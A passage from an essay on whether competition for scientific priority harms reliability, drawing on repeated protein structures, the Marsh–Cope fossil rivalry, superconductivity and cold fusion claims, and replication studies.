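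Whether a rushed first version is wasteful depends on how easily others can build on it. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species in 1960. If he had rushed out half of it a year earlier, someone else could have added the remaining species without repeating his work. A rushed protein structure can't be completed this way. Suppose a team could reach 2.5 Å in a year but stops after six months at 3.0 Å. Anyone who wants the better structure must grow new crystals and work for the full year, so the field spends eighteen months on what one careful team would have done in twelve.

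Hill and Stein estimate that solving a structure costs about $120,000 in 2024 dollars. Multiplying this by the number of repeated structures gives between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, depending on which repeats count as improvements. Also varying the cost per structure from $80,000 to $160,000 widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

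The upper figures overstate the cost of racing because they include every repeated structure, almost 55,000 of them, and scientists also return to a protein for other reasons, such as to see it attached to a different molecule. The lower figures include only the roughly 19,000 structures that fully improved on earlier ones, but counting all of these still assumes that none would have been needed if the first team had not feared a rival. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the years that drug developers spent waiting for a better structure, which would raise it. Hill and Stein offer the estimate only as an order of magnitude.

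### What the loser of a race loses

Rushing makes sense only if losing a race does a team serious harm. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein used the archive to measure that harm. They identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects, and compared the winners with the losers. Because both teams had finished before either could see the other's result, the difference should mostly reflect who came first.

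In one race, two teams determined the structure of the enzyme P450cam bound to the protein that supplies it with electrons. A team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week ahead of Leiden, and published in *Science* that June. Leiden's paper, in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, received 39 citations in five years, compared with 52 for Irvine's. The Leiden team noted that the two groups had found essentially the same arrangement. Because they had used different methods, the second paper was a valuable check on the first.

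Across all the races, losing reduced the chance of publication by 2.6 percentage points, from a base of 88 percent. Losers' papers appeared in lower-ranked journals (by 0.19 standard deviations) and were about 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. They received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners' papers, or 44 percent of each pair's total.

Laboratories at top-ranked universities won slightly more often than chance would predict, but adjusting for a team's record and reputation hardly changed the results. The winners' and losers' structures were about equally good, as the model predicts when both teams face the same pressure, so the winners did not get ahead by being sloppier.

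Journal editors seem to impose most of the penalty. When both papers were published in ranked journals, the losing paper received 16 percent fewer citations than the winner, but only 4 percent fewer than a winner in the same journal. Of the losing papers that appeared in leading journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90 percent were already under review when the rival's structure came out.

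The citation penalty also grew with the delay. Losers whose structures came out within about a month of the winner's lost no citations, while those about eight months behind lost around half. Weaker teams may take longer to publish, which would make delay look more harmful than it is. But if these estimates are roughly right, a team that spends two or three extra weeks on checks risks much less than scientists tend to assume.

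Some teams had collected their X-ray data but not yet finished the structure when they learned that a rival had beaten them. They took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that found out only after depositing theirs, and they tended to add further structures to the paper and write more about what the protein does. Once they could no longer be first, they had reason to be thorough, but the comparison leaves out teams that gave up at this stage.

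Part of the gap between these penalties and what scientists expected comes from the wording of Hill and Stein's survey, which described a very promising project scooped by a paper in *Science* early in the submission process. Hill and Stein therefore also looked at races in which one of the papers appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* and the loser found out about the loss soon after depositing. The table compares both sets of penalties with what scientists expected.

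| | All projects | Comparable projects | Scientists' expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance of still publishing after being scooped | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Loss of citations | 21% | 14% | 59% |
| Drop in journal rank (standard deviations) | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

On the fairer comparison, scientists overestimate the risk about threefold rather than ninefold, and they overestimate the loss of citations more than fourfold. Only 9 percent of those invited answered, and people who worry about rivals may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have been thinking of rivals whose work overlaps with theirs in ways the archive does not record.

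Some of the fear is reasonable for junior scientists. Hill and Stein followed the competing scientists for five years after each race and compared citations to their other work. Losers received 20 percent fewer citations than winners. Among scientists within seven years of their first publication, the difference was 34 percent, and the losers were also 12 percent less likely to publish again in the life sciences during those five years.

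## Marsh and Cope's race to name fossils

A zoologist who loses a race to name an animal keeps almost none of the credit, unlike a structural biologist who loses a race, because an animal can have only one valid name. Othniel Charles Marsh of Yale and Edward Drinker Cope of Philadelphia competed under this rule from about 1870 until the 1890s, naming fossil reptiles and mammals from the American West. Later palaeontologists have rejected most of the dinosaur species the two men named, but they have also rejected a great many named by people who were not racing. These rejections alone therefore do not justify popular accounts that treat the feud, known as the "Bone Wars", as proof that racing ruins science.

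### A famous mistake that came too early

The best-known error associated with the feud came before it began. Marsh and Cope were still on good terms in 1868, when they spent a week together at the fossil sites of Haddonfield, New Jersey, according to HistoryNet. The next year Cope published a reconstruction of *Elasmosaurus*, a long-necked marine reptile, with its head on the end of its tail. The Houston Museum of Natural Science's *The Bone Wars* (2019) recounts that Marsh pointed out the mistake, that Cope tried to buy up every copy of the journal, and that the humiliation set off the race.

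If so, the race cannot have caused the mistake. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* reports that the feud heated up in 1872, three years after the mistake. Joseph Leidy, the leading American palaeontologist of the day, soon corrected the error in print, in 1870, and *Elasmosaurus* is still a valid name.

### Why the naming rule favours scraps of bone

The International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN) maintains the rules for naming animals. Under its *Article 23. Principle of Priority*, the valid name of a species or genus is normally the oldest one properly published for it, even if that name was based on only part of the animal and a newer one on all of it. Marsh and Cope worked under an earlier version of this principle, which Strickland had defended against Darwin.

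A collector in 1875 with a single odd vertebra could wait for a skeleton, which might take years, or publish a paragraph and a name immediately. If the vertebra belonged to a new animal and later specialists could match it to better fossils, his name would stand. If it belonged to a known animal, his name would become a discarded synonym and he would lose very little. But if he waited and a rival published first, he would permanently lose the chance to name the animal. Publishing early could still fail if the bone was too poor to distinguish from those of other species, because the name would then be a *nomen dubium*, a doubtful name that nobody can apply to other fossils.

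In 1892 Cope named *Manospondylus* from "a couple of big vertebrae", according to Equatorial Minnesota (2014), a blog on the history of dinosaur names. The vertebrae probably came from the animal that Henry Fairfield Osborn named *Tyrannosaurus rex* in 1905, so under strict priority Cope's name would have had a claim to it. The modern code has an exception for such cases, which did not exist to discourage Marsh and Cope. A younger name keeps its place if nobody has used the older one as valid since 1899 and at least ten authors have used the younger one in at least 25 works over the past 50 years.

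### The horned mammals of 1872

The clearest case of haste involves the uintatheres, rhinoceros-sized plant-eaters with three pairs of bony knobs on their skulls. An army lieutenant dug up part of a skeleton in Wyoming in 1870. Marsh described it in 1871 as a new species, *anceps*, but placed it in *Titanotherium*, a genus from a different group of mammals.

In the summer of 1872, Leidy, Marsh and Cope were all working on fossils from the same region. Leidy published the name *Uintatherium robustum* that August, based on an incomplete skull and parts of the lower jaw. He also named a canine tooth *Uintamastix atrox*, taking it for part of a sabre-toothed carnivore. Eighteen days after Leidy named *Uintatherium*, Marsh and Cope each announced new genera. Marsh named *Tinoceras* and, within days, *Dinoceras*. Cope telegraphed the name *Loxolophodon* from the field, and an operator who could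 not read his handwriting turned it into "Lefalophodon".

Nearly all of these names belong to one species, now called *Uintatherium anceps*. The name combines Leidy's genus with the species name that Marsh published in 1871, when he misidentified the animal. Cope's genus *Eobasileus*, which he named that August for a related animal, is still valid. His telegram is good evidence for the third premise, that fear of a rival makes people stop sooner, because he had little reason to telegraph a Latin name from Wyoming unless he thought someone else was about to publish.

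Haste explains only some of the duplication, however. Specialists have now merged about 25 other species names into *Uintatherium anceps*. Leidy, Marsh and Cope coined ten of these in 1872 and 1873, but Marsh coined thirteen in 1885, when he published a long monograph on the group. By then his collectors had found complete skulls and he had studied the animals for more than a decade. Rivalry may have made him reluctant to give up names he had defended against Cope, but he was also a "splitter", a taxonomist who treats small differences between fossils as differences between species.

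### Apatosaurus and Brontosaurus

Marsh also coined both names in the most famous duplication of the period. In 1877 he named *Apatosaurus*, a giant long-necked dinosaur, from the partial skeleton of an animal that was not fully grown. Two years later he named a larger, more complete skeleton *Brontosaurus*. In 1903 the palaeontologist Elmer Riggs argued that Marsh had mistaken signs of youth for a difference between genera. *Apatosaurus* was the older name, so it replaced *Brontosaurus* in the scientific literature, though not in popular use.

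Riggs moved the 1879 skeleton into *Apatosaurus* but still considered it a separate species. In 2015 Emanuel Tschopp, Octávio Mateus and Roger Benson compared hundreds of features across dozens of skeletons and concluded that the differences were large enough for two genera. They could revive *Brontosaurus* because a properly published name stays available under the code. *Anatomy and systematics of the diplodocoid Amphicoelias altus* (2021) accepts the revival. It counts 24 valid species of long-necked dinosaur in the same rock formation, but notes that some researchers think many of them are growth stages of fewer species.

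*Brontosaurus* is a poor example of a false claim produced by a race. Marsh may well have hurried because Cope's men were digging in the same rocks. But specialists with far more skeletons and no such pressure have disagreed for over a century about whether *Brontosaurus* is a separate genus from *Apatosaurus*.

### How many of the names survived

Michael Benton, a palaeontologist at the University of Bristol, checked whether every dinosaur species named between 1824 and 2004 was still valid. His *Naming Dinosaur Species* (2010) credits Marsh with 98 species, 35 of them still valid. That total includes 18 early birds, which biologists classify as dinosaurs. Cope named 64 dinosaurs, and Corbyn's *Top dinosaur hunters are worst at naming* reports that only nine are still valid, the worst record of any author in the study.

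The table compares these figures with those for other authors. It also shows survival rates by the quality of the original fossil, calculated from counts in the University of Bristol's *Fossil quality and naming dinosaurs*.

| Dinosaur species, 1824–2004 | Named | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Cope | 64 | 14% |
| Marsh, including early birds | 98 | 36% |
| The 21 other authors who named more than ten | 503 | 46% |
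| Almost 300 less prolific authors | 735 | 60% |
| Based on isolated teeth and bones | 829 | 30% |
| Based on at least half a skull or skeleton | 572 | 75% |

The last two rows support the second premise, that waiting would have made the claims more reliable. A name based on a good skeleton has been two and a half times as likely to last as one based on scraps. In 1876, for example, Cope named four species of a horned dinosaur, *Dysganus*, from teeth found in Montana, and specialists now regard all four as doubtful. The University of Bristol's *All those names…* adds that optimism about incomplete fossils caused more errors than renaming known species did. The repeated naming of uintatheres was therefore not typical of how dinosaur names failed.

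But naming dinosaurs from scraps was normal practice at the time. In every decade before 1960, paleontologists based more new dinosaurs on poor fossils than on good ones. *How to find a dinosaur, and the role of synonymy in biodiversity* (Benton, 2008) found the highest error rates, above 50 percent, among dinosaurs from Europe, where Marsh and Cope were not competing. It also put the success rates of the three paleontologists who named the most dinosaurs, excluding birds, between 14 and 29 percent. The three were Marsh, Cope and Friedrich von Huene, a German who named most of his 71 species in the twentieth century and took no part in the feud.

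Other people who named fossils did not do much better. Santiago Roth, a Swiss-born collector in Argentina, named 111 species, many of them around 1900. *From fossil trader to paleontologist* reports that nearly 30 percent are invalid and another 35 percent need revision. The comparison is imperfect because Argentine palaeontologists were also feuding.

In *Skeletons in the Closet* (2001), the palaeontologist John Alroy tried to estimate how many invalid names remained undetected among North American mammals, many of which Marsh and Cope also named. Specialists strike out names every year and sometimes restore old ones. If they strike out valid names at a yearly rate x and restore invalid ones at a rate y, the valid share eventually settles at y/(x + y). With rates of 2 and 3 percent, it would settle at 60 percent. Alroy applied this method to some 5,200 names and found that specialists accepted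 69 percent of them but that at most 58 percent were really valid. *On the flux ratio method and the number of valid species* (Solow and Benton, 2010) later corrected an error in the method, so the exact percentages need some caution.

Alroy described names from 1870 to 1900 as "highly unreliable", as one would expect if the feud did damage. But the productive author with the lowest rate in his data, 26 percent, was Oliver Hay, who did most of his work on fossil mammals after both Marsh and Cope were dead. Davis also reported in *Times Higher Education* that Alroy's fuller study found recent names no more robust than those over a century old.

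Of Marsh and Cope's 162 names, 44 are valid, or 27 percent. At the 46 percent rate of the other prolific authors, about 74 would be. If the race caused the whole difference, it produced some 30 bad names, nearly a fifth of the 162. This is probably an overestimate, because some of the other authors worked recently and had much better fossils.

Comparing Marsh and Cope with other prolific authors could understate the harm from racing, because rivalry may be why they named so many species. Benton thinks the poor record of prolific authors comes mostly from splitting, but he also suggested to Corbyn that some were eager for the prestige and funding that new species bring, which authors can want without having a rival. Marsh's names have survived more than twice as often as Cope's, though both men were in the same race, so a good deal must have depended on the man and the fossils he could get.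 The counts are compatible with moderate harm from racing or with very little.

### What the rivalry yielded and how long correction took

The study of North American dinosaurs was still new when the rivalry began. According to HistoryNet, the first fossils from the continent that scientists identified as dinosaurs were some teeth that Ferdinand Hayden found in Montana in 1855. Even the 44 names that survive in Benton's counts are therefore a large advance, and they include *Stegosaurus*, *Triceratops* and *Allosaurus*. Some hurried names held up perfectly well. Cope named *Camarasaurus* in 1877, and palaeontologists have since found more than 530 specimens of it. (He named it twice that year, the other time as *Caulodon*.)

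The rivals paid for crews and dug quickly, so some of these animals probably became known years earlier. But Benton found that the number of valid new dinosaurs depends mainly on access to new fossil-bearing rocks and the number of palaeontologists at work, and the American West was opening up in the 1870s regardless of the feud. Equatorial Minnesota also blames the rivalry for driving Leidy out of the field, draining both men's fortunes and destroying the palaeontology department of the US Geological Survey, which presumably prevented some discoveries.

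Correction was slow even when someone spotted the problem early. In 1876 the British anatomist William Henry Flower wrote to *Nature* proposing to put all the rival uintathere names under *Uintatherium*. Marsh kept adding names for another nine years, and the next major revision of the family came in 1961. In the 1870s Marsh also named five species of small two-legged plant-eater from fragments, and later researchers repeatedly tried to rescue the names by combining them or assigning better fossils to them. *Enigmacursor mollyborthwickae, a neornithischian dinosaur from the Upper Jurassic Morrison Formation* (2025) recommends setting all five aside, about 150 years after Marsh published them.

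Until someone does such a revision, researchers who count species to trace the history of life also count the bad names. Alroy estimated that these researchers were overstating the diversity of North American fossil mammals by more than 19 percent.

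## Superconductivity and cold fusion claims announced before they were checked

Specialists took about 150 years to give up on some of Marsh's dinosaur names. Physicists and chemists usually test a sensational claim much sooner, because anyone who wants to build on it has to reproduce the result first. Researchers took between a few weeks and about two years to settle four famous claims, three about superconductors and one about nuclear fusion, and found only one of them to be true.

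### What a superconductor has to do

A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. It also pushes magnetic fields out of its interior (the Meissner effect). A convincing claim needs evidence of both, because other effects can look like either one. Resistance can plunge when an impurity in the sample changes structure or when there is a short circuit, and many ordinary materials weakly repel magnets.

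Physics Today's *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen* (1987) reports that physicists had several times mistaken a chance fall in resistance for superconductivity. A magnetic test gives clearer evidence, and the strength of the magnetic response also indicates how much of the sample is superconducting.

Physicists give critical temperatures in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero. Liquid nitrogen, a cheap coolant, boils at 77 K (−196 °C), and room temperature is about 295 K.

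### The race of 1987

From 1973 until 1986 the highest known critical temperature was 23 K. Then Johannes Georg Bednorz and Karl Alex Müller of IBM's Zurich laboratory reported signs of superconductivity near 30 K in an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. A Tokyo group confirmed their result late in 1986, and specialists around the world set aside their other work to study similar oxides. By the end of December, laboratories in Tokyo, Beijing and New Jersey had reached about 40 K.

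Maw-Kuen Wu of the University of Alabama in Huntsville worked with his mentor, Paul Chu of the University of Houston. The American Physical Society's *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System* calls them a long shot against IBM, Bell Labs, Argonne National Laboratory and groups in Russia, China and Japan. On 29 January 1987, according to a letter in The Scientist, Wu and his students found the first material that superconducts in liquid nitrogen. It was an oxide of yttrium, barium and copper with a critical temperature of about 93 K. *Physical Review Letters* received the team's two papers eight days later.

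Despite the hurry, the team gathered the essential evidence. They repeated the resistance measurement in Houston, reported a magnetic response, and sent a sample to Los Alamos National Laboratory. James Smith of Los Alamos, who described his laboratory as neutral, confirmed that the sample was superconducting.

Wu and Chu had not found out which part of the sample was superconducting. The sample was a green mixture of several substances, and the formula they published described the whole mixture. Within days of starting work on the material, rival groups identified the superconducting part as a black compound with one yttrium atom for every two of barium and three of copper. Wu and Chu's claim was therefore incomplete, but it was not overstated, because they had called the material "mixed-phase".

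The National Science Foundation announced the discovery on 16 February, but on a patent attorney's advice Chu withheld the ingredients until the papers came out on 2 March. The manuscript he sent to the journal named ytterbium (Yb) instead of yttrium (Y), and he corrected it shortly before publication. One research database still has "Yb" in the paper's title. Chu called this a typing error, while some rivals suspected a trap for anyone who leaked the recipe. It would have made a poor trap, because ytterbium also works. By mid-March physicists had used it in place of yttrium to make superconductors above 90 K.

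The secrecy delayed rivals only briefly. Researchers at Bellcore, a telephone industry laboratory, had made samples containing yttrium and barium on 3 January, before Wu's discovery, but their magnetic measurements had suggested that the yttrium oxide was probably not superconducting. On 25 February a Chinese newspaper named the ingredients of a superconductor made in Beijing. The Bellcore team measured the resistance of their old samples that day and found a superconducting transition at 91 K in two of them. The journal had their paper by 27 February.

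On 18 March, 48 days after the discovery, several groups presented materials that superconducted above 90 K at a physics meeting in New York that lasted most of the night. The basic recipe was to mix powders, heat them, press them into pellets and heat them again.

The same rush produced claims that did not hold up. Also in 1987, *Physical Review Letters* published *Superconductivity at 155 K*. Several groups saw resistance fall sharply near 240 K, and Chu said that superconductivity at that temperature might follow soon. Yet the record at normal pressure reached only 133 K in 1993 and stayed there until 2026. Irving (2026) reports in *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors* that a team led from the University of Houston has raised it to 151 K.

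In *A Case Study of a Scientific Error* (2020), the theorist Pascal Lederer describes how he came to co-write a mistaken paper on the new superconductors in 1988. Physicists corrected it within months. An editor at *Physical Review Letters* told Time magazine in 1987 that the journal had received 98 papers on the subject and created a new system to publish them faster. Most people remember the race for its correct paper, so its overall record looks better than it was.

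### Cold fusion

Nuclear fusion releases energy when light atomic nuclei join. The nuclei repel one another, so physicists usually try to force them together at temperatures like those inside stars. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton announced that they had achieved fusion in a glass jar at room temperature.

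They had passed an electric current between palladium and platinum electrodes in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask* (1989) reports that they claimed to get four times as much power out in heat as they put in as electricity. They also claimed to have detected neutrons, which fusion should produce.

Their rival was Steven Jones, a physicist at Brigham Young University, also in Utah, who was looking for much weaker signs of fusion. New Energy Times, a website sympathetic to cold fusion, reports that in September 1988 the US Department of Energy chose Jones to review Pons and Fleischmann's grant proposal. That December Jones proposed a collaboration, but it never happened.

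In February, Pons and Fleischmann learned that Jones planned to present his results in May, and they asked him to wait. All three agreed to mail their papers to *Nature* together from Salt Lake City airport on 24 March. But Pons and Fleischmann sent a paper to a chemistry journal on 11 March and held their press conference the day before the planned mailing. Jones considered the agreement broken and mailed his own paper. When the editor of *Nature* asked Pons and Fleischmann for more details about the paper they had submitted there, they replied that they were too busy and withdrew it.

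Axios' *The University of Utah claimed it achieved cold fusion 35 years ago* (2024) cites sociologist Bart Simon's explanation that university administrators staged the press conference to protect patent claims. New Energy Times attributes the press conference to the conflict with Jones. Both could be true, since patents also go to whoever is first and Jones was the competitor the administrators knew about.

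The obvious control was to run the same cell with ordinary water, which contains hardly any deuterium. If the cell heated up just as much, fusion could not be the cause of the heat. Pons and Fleischmann reported no such test in their paper.

The nuclear evidence was also faulty. Fleischmann and Pons inferred the neutrons from gamma rays. The American Physical Society's *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (1989) lists three errors in the gamma-ray data. The signal was narrower than their equipment could have recorded, a feature that gamma rays always leave in such a detector was missing, and the neutron rate they calculated was 40 times too high.

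Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment without a full description of it. Some estimated the size of the cell from newspaper photographs. A team at Caltech at first guessed one ingredient wrongly, and nearly 40 people at MIT began each day by reviewing the latest rumours. The rush to confirm the discovery produced unreliable reports of neutrons or other particles from groups in Hungary, India, Italy, Brazil, the Soviet Union and the United States, while hundreds of other attempts failed.

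By early May most physicists had rejected the cold fusion claim, but in August the University of Utah spent $4.5 million on a cold fusion institute. In November a panel appointed by the Department of Energy concluded that the evidence for a new nuclear process was "not persuasive". The neutrons that some laboratories had detected were about a trillion times too few to account for the heat. The panel estimated that the search had cost about $40 million worldwide.

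Rivalry probably explains the timing of the cold fusion announcement better than it explains the mistake. Pons and Fleischmann had worked on the idea for five years, partly with their own money, and another year of the same work might only have made them more confident in the result. But they could have run a control cell with ordinary water before announcing it.

Jones was in the same race and claimed far less. He reported neutrons barely above the natural background and no extra heat. Some later experiments with better detectors did not find even that small excess of neutrons, but few people would have reorganised their laboratories or asked Congress for money because of his claim.

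### Ranga Dias and manipulated data

In 2020 Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen superconducted at room temperature under enormous pressure. In March 2023 they reported in the same journal that a compound of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen did the same at 21 °C and at only about 10,000 times atmospheric pressure. *Nature* retracted the first paper in 2022 and the second in November 2023.

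Dias had rivals. Dumé (2025) reports in *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures* that other researchers had achieved superconductivity in hydrides, which are compounds of hydrogen, at 203 K in 2015 and at least 250 K in 2019. But few laboratories can test such claims. Researchers squeeze a sample that is usually only tens of micrometres across, less than the width of a human hair, between two diamonds.

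A day after Dias's 2023 paper came out, a team from Beijing and Illinois posted results for a related compound. The South China Morning Post reported that this compound became superconducting only at −203 °C and at more than 200 times the pressure Dias had reported. The results raised doubts about Dias's claim but couldn't refute it, because the two materials were different.

Members of his team did more to settle the matter. According to a University of Göttingen summary (2024), three inquiries found no misconduct. In a fourth, investigators interviewed the students who had worked on the experiments, and the students could not match the published data to their own measurements. Graduate students had repeatedly raised concerns, according to Inside Higher Ed.

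Eight of the 2023 paper's 11 authors asked *Nature* to retract it. Conover and Riordon report that the eight told the journal the paper did not accurately describe where the materials came from, how the team measured them or how it processed the data.

A panel of three physicists concluded that Dias had manipulated data in several studies, according to the Brazilian magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*. The university's president recommended his dismissal, and he no longer works there. Retraction Watch's *Superconductor researcher loses fifth paper* (2024) reports that *Physical Review Letters* retracted another paper after failing to locate the raw data behind figures that only Dias had supplied. Dias has denied misconduct and stands by his data.

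If the panel is right, rivalry explains little of why these papers were unreliable, because more time would not have fixed manipulated data. The fame and money from discovering a room-temperature superconductor would tempt someone to cheat even without rivals, and there is no good public evidence that fear of a particular rival influenced Dias.

The affair also harmed his honest competitors. *Superconductivity ‘damaged’ as researchers look to move on from retractions* (Banks, 2023) reports that the retractions and accusations had hampered recent progress. *Superconductivity Experts Speak Up for Hydride Research* (Rini) describes an independent analysis which concluded that superconductivity in certain other hydrides is probably genuine.

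### LK-99

On 22 July 2023, researchers connected with a small company in Seoul posted two papers within hours of each other. Both claimed that LK-99, a compound of copper, lead, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. The first paper had three authors, the most who can share a Nobel Prize, and the second had six. Many observers suspected that the authors were racing each other for credit, though the number of authors does not prove it.

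The papers described a simple recipe for LK-99. According to the University of Illinois (2023), researchers had tried dozens of times to repeat the result by 23 August, and many specialists were confident that LK-99 was not a room-temperature superconductor.

Copper sulphide, an impurity that forms along with LK-99, was the main cause of the apparent superconductivity. The Korean team had reported that LK-99's superconducting properties emerged at about 105 °C. According to ScienceAlert, Zhu and colleagues tested copper sulphide by itself and found that its resistance drops sharply at around 112 °C, when its crystal structure changes. They saw a similar drop in LK-99 samples that contained a lot of the impurity.

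A team at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of LK-99 without any copper sulphide. Tom's Hardware's *Science Journal Says LK-99 Superconductor Dream is Over* reports that the crystals were insulators. They also had a weak response to magnets, which came partly from traces of iron.

Like Wu and Chu in 1987, the Korean researchers had not identified which substance in their mixed sample produced the effects they saw. Wu and Chu were luckier, because their mixture contained a real superconductor. But they also had stronger evidence, since a neutral laboratory had confirmed their result with magnetic measurements.

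The checking was also hasty. The physicist Andrei Bernevig told Physics World that much of the early work "was rushed and statements from all sides were unchecked". He and his Princeton colleague Leslie Schoop first tried to identify the material, and found at least three components in their best crystal.

### When rivals correct a claim quickly

| Claim | Rivals | What the claimants left out | Who checked | Time taken |
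|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor above 90 K, 1987 | IBM, Bell Labs, Tokyo, Beijing and others | Which part of the sample was superconducting | Los Alamos and the rivals | Confirmed within weeks |
| Cold fusion, 1989 | Steven Jones | A test with ordinary water, and a full description | Hundreds of laboratories and a government panel | Six weeks to broad rejection, seven months to the panel's report |
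| Dias, 2020 and 2023 | Other high-pressure laboratories | Sound data, according to investigators | Other scientists, the journals, his co-authors and his university | About two years for the first paper, eight months for the second |
| LK-99, 2023 | Perhaps one another | Separating the compound from its impurities | Dozens of laboratories | About a month |

Correction was fastest when the recipe was cheap, the authors had published it, and many laboratories had the skill and equipment to try it. LK-99 met all three conditions, as did the 1987 superconductor once its ingredients were known. Hundreds of laboratories tried cold fusion, which needed only a jar, some metal and heavy water, but missing details slowed them down. The high-pressure experiments were expensive and difficult, so few laboratories could attempt them.

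A failed attempt to reproduce a result must also count against the claim. The Department of Energy panel observed that scientists can usually confirm or disprove a discovery within a few months if the experiment is not too complicated. Cold fusion was an exception because even its strongest supporters said the experiment worked only some of the time for unknown reasons. They could therefore explain away any number of failures, which is why the panel did not say that all the claims had been disproved.

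Many people repeated these experiments even though, as Romero argued, the priority rule gives little credit for repeating someone else's work. In 1987, anyone who wanted to find a better superconductor had good reason to start by making the new one. Rivals check a claim when they need the result for their own next step, or when it would overturn so much that refuting it would also bring attention. A result of middling importance offers neither incentive, so these famous cases probably make correction by rivals look more dependable than it usually is.

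### Claims from 2025 and 2026

By these standards, the most serious recent claim will be slow to check. In October 2025, Song, Ma and colleagues reported in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* that a material made of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen superconducts at up to 298 K, but only at about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. They had competition from another group, which had already reported a drop in resistance at 274 K in a similar material.

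Song and colleagues kept testing after their first good result and reported 13 experimental runs. In two samples, the resistance fell to zero within the limits of measurement. A strong magnetic field lowered the critical temperature of one sample by about 11 K, as expected for a superconductor. They also disclosed that one measurement showed an impossible negative resistance, which they attributed to a circuit fault.

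The team did not measure the Meissner effect, because the samples were only 10 to 20 micrometres across and would have given very weak signals. Sven Friedemann of the University of Bristol, who was not involved, told Dumé that the measurements strongly suggest superconductivity but leave some doubt about which crystal structure is responsible. The experiments damaged at least 70 pairs of diamonds, so few rivals are likely to repeat them within a month.

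Two other groups have reported signs of superconductivity at room temperature and normal pressure, and they differ in how much they claim. In one of these reports, *Signs of Possible High-Temperature Superconductivity in Graphite Intercalated with Lithium-Based Alloys*, Ksenofontov, Minkov and colleagues (2025) report electrical and magnetic signs at 240 to 350 K in treated graphite. They estimate that less than 0.1 percent of the material is superconducting, and acknowledge that the graphite's ordinary magnetism might explain the results instead.

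Bondarenko, Prokhorov and colleagues (2026), in *High-Temperature Superconductivity of the Fe-Se-H compound*, measured how a powder of iron, selenium and hydrogen absorbs microwaves in a magnetic field. They write that the results "confirm" superconductivity at 22 °C, although microwave absorption is not one of the two standard tests for it. Ksenofontov's team presented superconductivity in its material only as a possibility, so if neither material turns out to be a superconductor, only Bondarenko's team will have published a false claim. As of 26 November 2026, nobody has confirmed a room-temperature superconductor, according to Naru News' *What is superconductivity*.

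Chu, still at Houston, is among the researchers trying to make such claims easier to check. Zeng, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Validation of Superconductivity through Contact-Free Detection of Persistent Supercurrents*, warn that artificial intelligence is helping to propose candidate materials faster than laboratories can test them. Their method detects the magnetic field produced by a current that keeps flowing by itself in a superconductor. They cool a sample near a magnet to start a current, take the magnet away, and let the sample warm up beside a sensitive detector. If the sample is a superconductor, its field vanishes abruptly at the critical temperature, and repeating the test with the magnet reversed reverses the field.

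The method needs no wires attached to the sample and works on crystals less than a tenth of a millimetre across. An iron-based rod guides the field, so the detector can sit about two centimetres away and leave room for the diamond press. So far the team has tried the method only at normal pressure on known superconductors, including crystals of the yttrium compound from 1987.

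## How much of the replication crisis competition explains

Dozens of laboratories tested LK-99 within a month, but few published findings get that kind of attention. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* cites an estimate that psychologists have tried to repeat less than 1 percent of their field's research. In the 2010s, researchers began repeating published studies in large batches, and about half of the results did not reappear, a problem known as the replication crisis.

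Many people blame competition for the replication crisis. "Competition" can mean a race between two laboratories for the same result, many teams testing the same idea, or pressure to publish a lot regardless of what others do. All three can fill journals with false findings, but only some of that harm comes from rivalry.

### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where it could. While 97 percent of the original studies had found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, only 36 percent of the replications did. The effects in the replications were on average half as large as those in the original studies.

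A larger project, SCORE, published its results in April 2026. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). SCORE's *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from economics to education.

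For about 49 percent of the papers, the replication found a significant effect in the same direction as the original. For another 40 percent it found no clear effect, and for 10 percent it found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median effect, measured as a correlation, shrank from 0.25 to 0.10. Tim Parker, a biologist who did not take part, told The New York Times (2026) that the rate was in line with earlier, smaller studies.

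Few of these failures can be bad luck, because a typical replication had a better than 99 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size originally reported. But a failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false, since the people or circumstances may have differed in a way that matters. The success rate also depends on how it is measured, and ranged from 29 to 75 percent across the 13 measures that Tyner and colleagues tried.

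The replication study lists the popular explanations for low replication rates, including small samples, unpublished negative results and questionable research practices, but does not test any of them. We therefore cannot tell from the failure rate alone how much harm rivalry does.

### When many teams test the same idea

Competition can make published findings less reliable even if every scientist is patient and honest. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked out how. Suppose n teams independently test the same idea, and readers learn only that at least one of them found an effect. The chance that the idea is true is then

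R(1 − βⁿ) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ − Rβⁿ)

R is the ratio of true to false ideas among those that scientists test. The false-positive rate, α, is the chance that a study finds an effect when none exists. The miss rate, β, is the chance that a study fails to detect a real effect.

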